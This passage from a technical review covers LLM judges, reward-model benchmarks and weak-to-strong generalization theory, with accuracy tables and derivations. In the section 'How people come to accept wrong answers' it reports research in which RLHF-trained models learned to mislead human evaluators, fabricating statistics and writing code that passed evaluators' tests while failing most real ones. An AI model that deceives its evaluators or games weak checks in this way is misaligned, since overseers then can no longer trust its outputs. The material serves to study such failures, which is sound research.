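| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The models were better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems, but in coding the reverse was true. This may be because a wrong step in a calculation is visible on the page, while a bug may matter only for unusual inputs. The judges saw only the text of the programs, so they couldn't run the code to find bugs. With only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but most of the coding gaps are far larger.

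Over all four subjects, the models judged pairs about as accurately as they solved questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. This comparison makes the models look better at judging than they are, because they had only two answers to choose from when judging, while many of the knowledge questions had up to ten options.

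### How accuracy changes with the strength of the judge

With the same instructions for every judge, accuracy on JudgeBench rose steeply with the model's capability.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

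These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the top score is a poor guide to what the best judges can do in 2026. The increase in score with model size within the Llama family is more informative. The last two models reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of their lead.

A judge can score below 50% without preferring wrong answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 0, because its two verdicts on each pair would contradict each other. One that chose at random each time would score 25%.

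This scoring rule also complicates the comparison with reward models. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models that output a single number, and these scored between 59% and 64%. One, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reached 62.3%, against 40.9% for the ordinary version of that model used as a judge. The team takes this as a sign that a specialised verifier made from a weak model could judge a stronger one. That may be right, but a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. If the ordinary Llama model's contradictory verdicts had been replaced with random choices, it would have scored between 41% and 70%, depending on how many verdicts were contradictory. Four of the five reward models also scored exactly 50% on coding, no better than chance.

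The weakest and strongest judges in the table are 40 points apart on JudgeBench, compared with about 12 points in OpenAI's 2023 experiment. The rule on contradictory verdicts explains part of the difference. Ordinary preference data also narrows the gap between judges. In many pairs the better answer also looks better, which helps weak judges, and noisy labels lower the measured accuracy of strong ones.

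According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the RewardBench 2 benchmark contains 1,865 cases, most of which set one good answer against three bad ones. Guessing is right 25% of the time on those cases. If its mistakes were independent, a reward model that ranked the good answer above each bad one 80% of the time would put it first only 51% of the time. *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

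The original RewardBench had become so easy that it no longer distinguished well between good reward models. Tan and colleagues report accuracies of up to 97% on its reasoning questions and suspect that developers had trained on some of the same data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

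The audit *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that ranks highly on one may be strong on only one kind of pair. For every judge, raw agreement on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.2 points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

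A capable model can also judge badly if developers ask it in the wrong way. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an attempt at Anthropic to use a base model's own preferences to correct weak labels on production data. The model had to answer A or B in a single token, and its preferences were too weak to be useful. The team suspects the problem was how they asked, because they did not try letting the model reason before it answered.

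### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. Each took about an hour to write and check. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all the questions, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges were then given 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and had to pick the correct answer in each pair.

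The table gives each judge's agreement with the human verdicts as kappa. For a judge that never declares a tie, a kappa of 0.78 means it is right on 89% of pairs, and 0.30 means 65%.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly | Same wrong questions, with a human reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
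| Phi 4, 14 billion | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5, 34 billion | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. The judges lacked the knowledge they needed, but could use it when it was supplied. They did far better on the same questions and answers once they had a correct answer to compare against (last column). This largely rules out the explanation that these questions were simply harder for any judge.

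However, the reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human one, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Such mistakes occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

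A serious problem for weak supervision is that a weak supervisor's labels are least reliable on the questions it can't answer, which are also the questions where a stronger model could most surpass it.

### Judges no better than the model they evaluate

A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful if someone can measure and correct its bias. Suppose a judge approves 85% of a model's 100,000 answers, and an expert also judges 500 of those answers. The judge approves 84% of the 500 and the expert approves 78%, so the judge's approval rate is about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the full set is 79%.

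Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out how many expert labels this can save. They write ρ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the expert labels can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels.

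If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the truth 80% of the time but provides no information. A more realistic judge might approve 85% of the correct answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones, which also gives 80% agreement. Its ρ² is 0.18, so 1,000 expert labels would be worth about 1,220. Even a judge that rejected every wrong answer, along with a quarter of the correct ones, would make them worth only 1,600.

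Without correction, a weak judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case. The exceptions on MMLU occurred when top models judged the much weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Their theorem also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they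 assess.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average quality. It doesn't limit what a student can learn from the labels, because the student can also use its own knowledge.

### The surface cues

The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether lists padded with repetition would fool judges, and GPT-4 was fooled less often than the others.

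By 2026, the preference for longer answers had almost disappeared in one large test. *Reliability without Validity* found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the judge's verdict across all 21 judges. The test used a single set of instructions, and a correlation near zero doesn't quite prove that length had no influence. If the longer answers were usually better, for example, a fair judge would have preferred them more often.

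*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can ignore style when judging answers. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the plainer style in three of them, the same style in three, and the more elaborate style in three. *RM-Bench* evaluated nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

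This seems to conflict with the tiny length effect in the 2026 audit, but the two tests differ. The audit used language models that followed written instructions, while most reward models only produce a score and can't be told to ignore style. Errors in RM-Bench are also hard to find. *RM-R1* (2025) counts 757 maths or coding problems among the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, and judges rely on style most when they can't find the error.

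Many judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and JudgeBench scores give a rough idea of how often. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored 33.1%. If at least half of its consistent verdicts were right, it failed to give a consistent verdict on at least a third of the pairs. o3-mini at high effort got 80.9% of the pairs right, so it failed to give a consistent verdict on at most 19.1%.

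Stronger judges seem less sensitive to the order of the answers, but position bias persists. *Reliability without Validity* reports severe position bias in two judges in commercial use, above 0.10 on its measure, although both gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time, so repeating the test without swapping the answers can't reveal this bias.

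The evidence that judges are swayed by a confident tone and by agreement with the user comes mainly from people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they sounded assertive or agreed with the user. In their experiment on reading comprehension, evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. It isn't clear from this work how much either effect shrinks in stronger judges.

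Knowledge should help a judge resist both. If the user in the coat example adds "I think it was £96", the wrong answer now also agrees with the user. A judge that has done the calculation can discount the agreement, but one that hasn't may take it as a further sign that the answer is right.

A weak judge may pick the worse answer because it resembles the judge's own writing. When Krumdick and colleagues had judges mark single answers, the judges accepted wrong answers more often, on average, if they had written them. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference could also make its judgments worse. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer. Kappa fell by 0.07 for the much smaller Qwen model and by 0.04 for Llama. The results give no sign that stronger judges are less affected, but the uncertainties are as large as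 most of these differences.

A judge may also share the writer's blind spots. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. A preference for its own style can't explain the drop, since Claude wrote both answers in each pair. The second set was somewhat harder in general, but GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by less than 3 points.

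Shared blind spots also make voting among several judges less useful. A majority vote corrects errors that judges make independently, but three judges that make identical mistakes are no more accurate than one. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the independence of judges' errors as part of their reliability.

### What remains when a bias is gone

Developers can remove some of these biases by showing each pair in both orders, or by comparing answers of similar length and style. This prevents one kind of mistake, but it doesn't make the judge better at finding errors in the answers.

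The weak judge in the coat example was right on 44% of pairs where the longer answer was wrong and on 76% of pairs where the longer answer was right. If the two cases are equally common, its average accuracy is 60%. Without its preference for long answers, it would guess whenever it missed the error, and its accuracy would still be 60%. If the longer answer were right in 60% of pairs, removing the preference would lower accuracy from 63% to 60%. Removing it could still be worthwhile, because a policy can exploit a preference for length far more easily than it can exploit guesses.

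JudgeBench comes close to testing this on real judges. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which limits differences in style, and each judge compares them in both orders. GPT-4o was still right on only 56.6% of pairs, and the best reward model on 64.3%. Krumdick and colleagues also swapped the order, and their judges still did badly on questions they couldn't answer.

### How people come to accept wrong answers

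People make these mistakes too, and reinforcement learning can make them more common. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

The team trained the reading model once with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the team had too little human data to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

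Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts, and had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
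| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

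Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't making less effort. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Models trained on the true answers instead became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

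After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and produced more convincing false evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

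The programming result is the less surprising of the two because the team designed the reward to imitate a weak check. The general reward model is closer to ordinary practice and had a similar effect. The time limits also matter, because most people need around 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and evaluators with three minutes could only search it for relevant parts. More time would probably have helped, though the study didn't measure by how much.

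Developers often check a new model by reading a sample of its answers. Wen and colleagues warn that this may not reveal the problem, because the answers can mislead developers in the same way they mislead the evaluators.

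## What a stronger model learns from flawed labels

The cross-entropy loss trains a strong student to reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. The student can therefore improve on the supervisor only where it can't fit those mistakes or hasn't yet fitted them when training stops. How many mistakes remain unfitted depends largely on whether they follow a pattern the student can learn.

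### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a labeller flips each label at random with probability ε, and take a large group of similar pairs in which the first answer is better. A share 1 − ε of the labels favours the first answer, so the average loss over the group is lowest at P = 1 − ε. The gap between the two scores is then

ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The better answer scores higher than the worse one whenever the fraction of flipped labels, ε, is below one half. With 30% of labels flipped, the gap between their scores is 0.85, and a student with enough data can rank every pair correctly.

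The student needs more labels when some are randomly flipped. At ε = 30%, every 100 labels contain on average 70 correct and 30 wrong ones, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 40 instead of 100. The student then needs roughly (100/40)² ≈ 6 times as many labels to detect a faint sign of quality.

Systematic errors are concentrated in pairs that share a feature. The same formula applies within those pairs, with ε as the fraction of their labels that is wrong. If ε exceeds one half, the gap is negative and the student gives the worse answer the higher score, an outcome that more data makes more certain.

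Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 pairs and gets 300 wrong. The better answer is the shorter one in 400 pairs and the longer one in the other 600. Suppose the student can already tell which answer is better and which is longer in every pair, and only has to learn how many points to give an answer for being better and how many for being longer.

| Where the 300 errors fall | Wrong labels, better answer shorter | Wrong labels, better answer longer | Student's accuracy |
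|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100% |
| All where the better answer is shorter | 300 of 400 (75%) | 0 of 600 | 60% |

Let a be the points the student gives for quality and b the points it gives for length. The better answer leads by a + b when it is longer and by a − b when it is shorter. If the errors are scattered, both leads end up at 0.85, so a is 0.85 and b is 0, which means the student learns to ignore length.

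If all the errors fall on pairs whose better answer is shorter, a − b settles at ln(100/300), or −1.10. The student then gives length more weight than quality, even though its features identify the better answer in every pair. Its accuracy is 60%, below the supervisor's 70%, because the supervisor labelled 100 of the difficult pairs correctly and the student has no feature that distinguishes them. A student that could also distinguish those 100 pairs would match the supervisor at 70%.

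The errors do this damage only because they outnumber the correct labels in their group. If the better answer were shorter in 700 of the 1,000 pairs, the same 300 errors would make up only 43% of that group, and the student could still rank every pair correctly.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that no separate random process corrupts a weak model's labels. The model gets certain inputs wrong and would get them wrong again, so its errors are never strictly random. They can still look random to the student if it can't find the pattern with the features and data it has. This may happen when an error comes from some quirk of a small network and the student is larger, but it won't happen when the error depends on length.

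### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this by giving students labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. In the simplest version, they trained small classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numbers. The weak supervisors used only the first part of each list and the student used all of it, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

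These students barely improved on their supervisors. The team then randomly flipped some of the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on the flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

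The team repeated the comparison on the language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. One set had random errors, one had all its errors on the longest prompts, and one had them all on the examples that the strong ceiling model got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between the sets.

The students' progress during training also depended on the type of error. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then began to reproduce the mistakes. This happened much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, presumably because length is an easy feature to learn.

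In the most extreme test, the team stated the weak label in every prompt by adding text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell to 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The labels were as accurate as before, and the student still had its knowledge of the subject, but it could now fit the labels perfectly by copying them from the prompt.

Standard remedies for random label noise did little for real weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried a loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students copied the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This fits the third version of the science-question test, since adding random errors leaves the systematic ones in place.

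### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three tasks, including reward modelling. On the benchmarks, agreement fell especially sharply on examples the supervisor had mislabelled. The team saw the same trend when they measured cross-entropy loss instead of counting matching predictions.

This fits earlier research on distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions. The learning network often fails to match those predictions closely, even when it has the capacity to do so.

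On reward modelling, however, PGR stayed low as students grew, so lower agreement with the supervisor isn't enough to raise PGR. If a supervisor is right on 60% of pairs, a student that rejects another 10% of the wrong labels gains 4 percentage points of accuracy, but it loses all 4 if it also rejects another 6.7% of the correct ones. The ceiling also rises with model size, so a larger student has to gain more points to keep the same PGR.

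### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is a change to the training objective that makes it easier for the student to depart from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues add a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the student's probability that the correct answer is "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's soft label. f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The team sets the rounding threshold so that half the predictions in each batch round to 1, which suits benchmarks with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. α sets the weight of the student's prediction.

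This loss is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂

Suppose the supervisor's label is 0.3 and the student's probability is 0.8, which rounds to 1. Under the ordinary loss, the target of 0.3 pulls the student's answer towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes".

Once α is above 0.5, the target for an example is always on the side of the student's rounded prediction, however confident the supervisor is. The weak labels therefore matter most early in training. In the OpenAI experiments, α rose steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, it passed 0.5 after about 13% of training, and from then on the loss mostly reinforced their existing predictions. This works well if those predictions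 are better than the labels, but if they are worse, it can entrench them.

On the language benchmarks, the early predictions of large students were evidently good. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, they matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on.

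Smaller students did slightly worse with the method than with ordinary training, and the method didn't help on some benchmarks. It also didn't help on reward modelling, possibly because the students' early judgements of chatbot answers were no better than the supervisor's, so there was little worth reinforcing, though the team didn't test this.

### When disagreement is an improvement

Theorists have tried to work out when a student's departures from the weak labels make it more accurate. If error means the average squared distance from the truth, a piece of algebra connects the student and the supervisor:

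supervisor's error = student's error + misfit + 2C

The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. C is the average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor). It is positive when the student's predictions lie between the supervisor's and the truth.

A student that disagrees with its supervisor can be more or less accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the true value is 1 and the supervisor's label is 0.2, which has a squared error of 0.64. If the student predicts 0.6, its squared error is 0.16, but if it predicts 0, its squared error is 1. The reduction in error always equals the misfit plus 2C. The misfit is the squared difference between the student's prediction and the label, and C is (prediction − label) × (true value − prediction). The misfit and C are both 0.16 when the student predicts 0.6, but when it predicts 0, the misfit is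 0.04 and C is −0.2.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which C can't be negative. The gain is then at least as large as the misfit. Their main theorem assumes that

- training uses squared error;
- the student finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all the data, within the set of functions it can learn;
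- that set is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it;
- the set contains the true function.

The student ends at the function in its set that is closest to the supervisor. Since the set is convex and contains the truth, moving the student slightly towards the truth keeps it in the set. That move can't bring it closer to the supervisor, which is enough to prove that C can't be negative.

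In linear models like those of Li and Cai, the misfit corresponds to the part of the supervisor's error that the student filters out.

Charikar and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data and on predictions of molecular properties such as solubility. The gain closely tracked the misfit. In one molecular dataset, they trained students with eight different supervisors and ranked the students by the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest value was also the most accurate, though its error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90. The conditions for the result hold only approximately in real data, and the method needs true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

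They also had the model with the better representation supervise the worse one, and the misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain in accuracy only if the student can represent the truth better than its supervisor. A larger student isn't guaranteed to do so. When the team gave both networks very little pretraining data, the deeper one learned the worse representation.

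Reward models use a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The extension still requires a convex set or, in a weaker version for classification, a student that blends the outputs of several strong models. A linear layer on a frozen network meets the convexity condition under squared error, but a network whose weights can all change generally doesn't. Most reward models are the second type, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

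### How correct labels can outvote wrong ones

Lang and colleagues take another approach, which applies directly to classification. They consider each example's neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, it can't copy a wrong label without also getting some correctly labelled neighbours wrong. Those extra errors add more to its training loss than it saves by fitting the supervisor's mistake.

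This requires wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion. Its strength is a number c. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and disagreement is the share of examples on which the student's answer differs from the weak label. The formula guarantees an improvement when disagreement is below 1.5cα. The theorem also requires the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well, and it adds a penalty for each example on which the student's answer changes between neighbours.

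Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and left the rest unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier that used SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

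| True label | Rule's error | Expansion c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. Its overall accuracy would not have shown this difference. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule perfectly and been no more accurate.

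*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends this theory by proposing that the correction comes from "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the weak supervisor can use and one that only the strong student can use. The student learns the two patterns together and can then apply its own pattern where the supervisor's fails.

This theory suggests that a length bias in preference labels would be hard to correct. If a supervisor prefers a wrong answer because it is long, it would probably mislabel most paraphrases of that answer too, since they are also long. The stronger model would then have few correctly labelled neighbours from which to correct the error. Nobody has yet measured expansion on the OpenAI preference data, so this is only a prediction.

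### Bias, variance and new mistakes

Some theories explain why stopping training early can help. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the supervisor is a simple network with randomly chosen features. The student's error consists of bias, which is the error of the average student over many possible supervisors, and variance, which is how much students differ from one supervisor to another. During training, the bias falls and the variance rises because the student first learns what the supervisors have in common and then the peculiarities of its own supervisor. With unlimited training, the student's error equals the supervisor's, but stopping at the right time can make it much lower.

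*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a compatible result for linear regression. The student fully copies the supervisor's error in the patterns it learns, and suppresses the supervisor's variance in the patterns it doesn't learn. Both analyses use models far simpler than a language model, but their results match the rise and fall in accuracy that the OpenAI team saw when students were much larger than their supervisors.

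Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply similar ideas to preference data. They drop the convexity assumption and use squared error, which gives the bound

student's error ≤ (√(supervisor's error) + √misfit)²

This bound can't guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor, because the right-hand side is never smaller than the supervisor's error. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error could be as high as 0.09. In this worst case, the student is further from the truth wherever it departs from the supervisor.

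Their experiments suggest that some departures are harmful, because a student can add confident mistakes that its supervisor never made. They trained Llama models in four ways on two datasets of human preferences, mainly about safety, then looked for "blind-spot" errors, in which the student is confidently wrong on a pair where the supervisor was unsure. On one dataset, these made up 46% of the student's errors with one training method but only 0.2% with another.

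Blind-spot errors were more common when the student's confidence varied more between pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Osooli and colleagues call this exploratory because it rests on eight combinations of method and dataset. Part of the correlation follows from the definition of these errors, since a student whose confidence is always near 50% can't be confidently wrong. The team calculated confidence from the probabilities that policies gave to answers, so the results may not apply to reward models that output a score.

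### Why reward modelling gained so little

Random errors in the test labels do not change the performance gap recovered (PGR) on average, so noisy human labels are the least convincing explanation for why student models gained so much less on chatbot preferences than on the benchmarks.

A better candidate explanation is that the supervisors' errors were easy to copy. Students on reward modelling repeated most of their supervisors' mistakes, and any language model can detect features such as length or formatting. The experiment with the weak label in the prompt shows that copying can eliminate the gain. But that experiment and the tests with errors on the longest prompts both used language benchmarks. The team did not report which features predicted the reward-modelling supervisors' errors, so the evidence is indirect.

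Two results suggest that copying the supervisor's errors doesn't fully explain the low performance gap recovered (PGR) on reward modelling. Larger students copied fewer errors, yet their PGR stayed low. Stopping training at the best point added only about 5 percentage points of PGR, and the gain should have been larger if students had learned what people prefer first and the supervisor's errors later. But a student might learn a length bias as early as it learns about quality, in which case no stopping point would separate the two.

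The other possible explanation is that pretrained models do not represent human preferences prominently. The gain from generative fine-tuning supports this, though that gain could also come from information in the answers. The failure of the confidence loss is also consistent with this explanation, since that method needs a student whose own judgements are good.

Burns and colleagues measured how prominent a concept is inside a network, though they reported the results only for the benchmarks. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal representation without changing the network. With true labels, a probe on the original model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole network. After they fine-tuned the network on weak labels, a new probe trained with true labels reached 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of students fine-tuned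 on weak labels alone. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right distinction easier to find inside the network, even though the student's own answers didn't make full use of it. The same test on reward models would show whether they also represent more about quality than their scores reflect.

A student model's tendency to copy its supervisor's errors and its weak representation of quality probably make each other worse. If a supervisor often prefers longer answers, its labels partly fit both "choose the better answer" and "choose the longer answer". A student that represents length clearly and quality weakly will tend to learn length first. Generative fine-tuning could help by making quality easier to learn, so its success doesn't show which problem matters more.

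A more direct test would randomly flip the human preference labels until they were as inaccurate as the weak supervisor's. If a student trained on them came close to the ceiling, the pattern in the supervisor's errors would be the main obstacle. If it still gained little, the preference itself would be hard to learn. The test would need a lot of data, because detecting a faint sign of quality takes roughly 11 times as many pairs with 65% accurate labels as with perfect ones. Burns and colleagues ran this comparison on the language benchmarks but did not report one for reward modelling.

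## Training methods that get more out of weak labels

A developer who can't improve the supervisor can still change how the student uses the supervisor's labels. Training on hard labels weights every pair equally, even though the supervisor is more confident in some choices than others. One simple change is to give more weight to the labels the supervisor is confident in.

### Giving confident labels more weight

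Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, build this into direct preference optimization (DPO) and call the result confidence-weighted DPO, or CW-DPO. A small model first learns to score answers from human comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It then scores the answers in new pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair gets the label "better". The strong model trains on these labels with DPO, but the loss for each pair is multiplied by a weight:

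C = 2σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1

Here s₁ is the small model's score for the answer it prefers, and s₂ is its score for the other answer. A pair with a gap of 0.2 between the scores gets a weight of 0.10, and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.76, so the second pair counts more than seven times as much.

Soft labels have a similar effect. DPO starts with a policy identical to the reference model, so P is 0.5 for every pair, and at that point a soft label of 0.55 and a hard label with a weight of 0.10 change the policy by the same amount. Later in training, the soft label stops the gap between the two answers from widening once the policy's P reaches 0.55, whereas training on the weighted hard label keeps widening it slowly.

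In the main comparison, the small model learned from human labels on 30% of the data and labelled the other 70%. A second copy of the student trained with ordinary DPO on human labels for all the data. A separate reward model then scored each trained policy's answers against those the student gave before preference training. The table gives the share of prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher, so 50% would mean no improvement.

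| Data | 1.3B student, all human labels | 1.3B student, CW-DPO | 7B student, all human labels | 7B student, CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The smaller student's labeller had 125 million parameters, and the larger student's had 500 million. CW-DPO beat full human labelling in seven of the eight comparisons, losing only on the combined data with the smaller student.

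Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the baseline varies between experiments. For the 1.3-billion-parameter student on the combined data, training on human labels gave 64.4% in the paper's experiment on filtering and 71.5% in its comparison of student sizes. That 7.1-point difference is larger than all but one of the margins in the table.

The filtering experiment is better evidence, because it kept the same labeller and student and changed only how the labels were used. When the 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on every weak label with equal weight, it averaged 66.7% over the harmlessness, helpfulness and combined data. Training on only the most confident 30% of the labels raised this to 70.0%, and CW-DPO, which keeps all the labels but weights them, reached 71.8%. Weighting also avoids the need to choose a cut-off, which is useful because the best cut-off varied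 between datasets.

Weighting can't correct a supervisor that is confidently wrong. Afzali and colleagues added harmful answers, labelled as preferred, to the small model's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the CW-DPO student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

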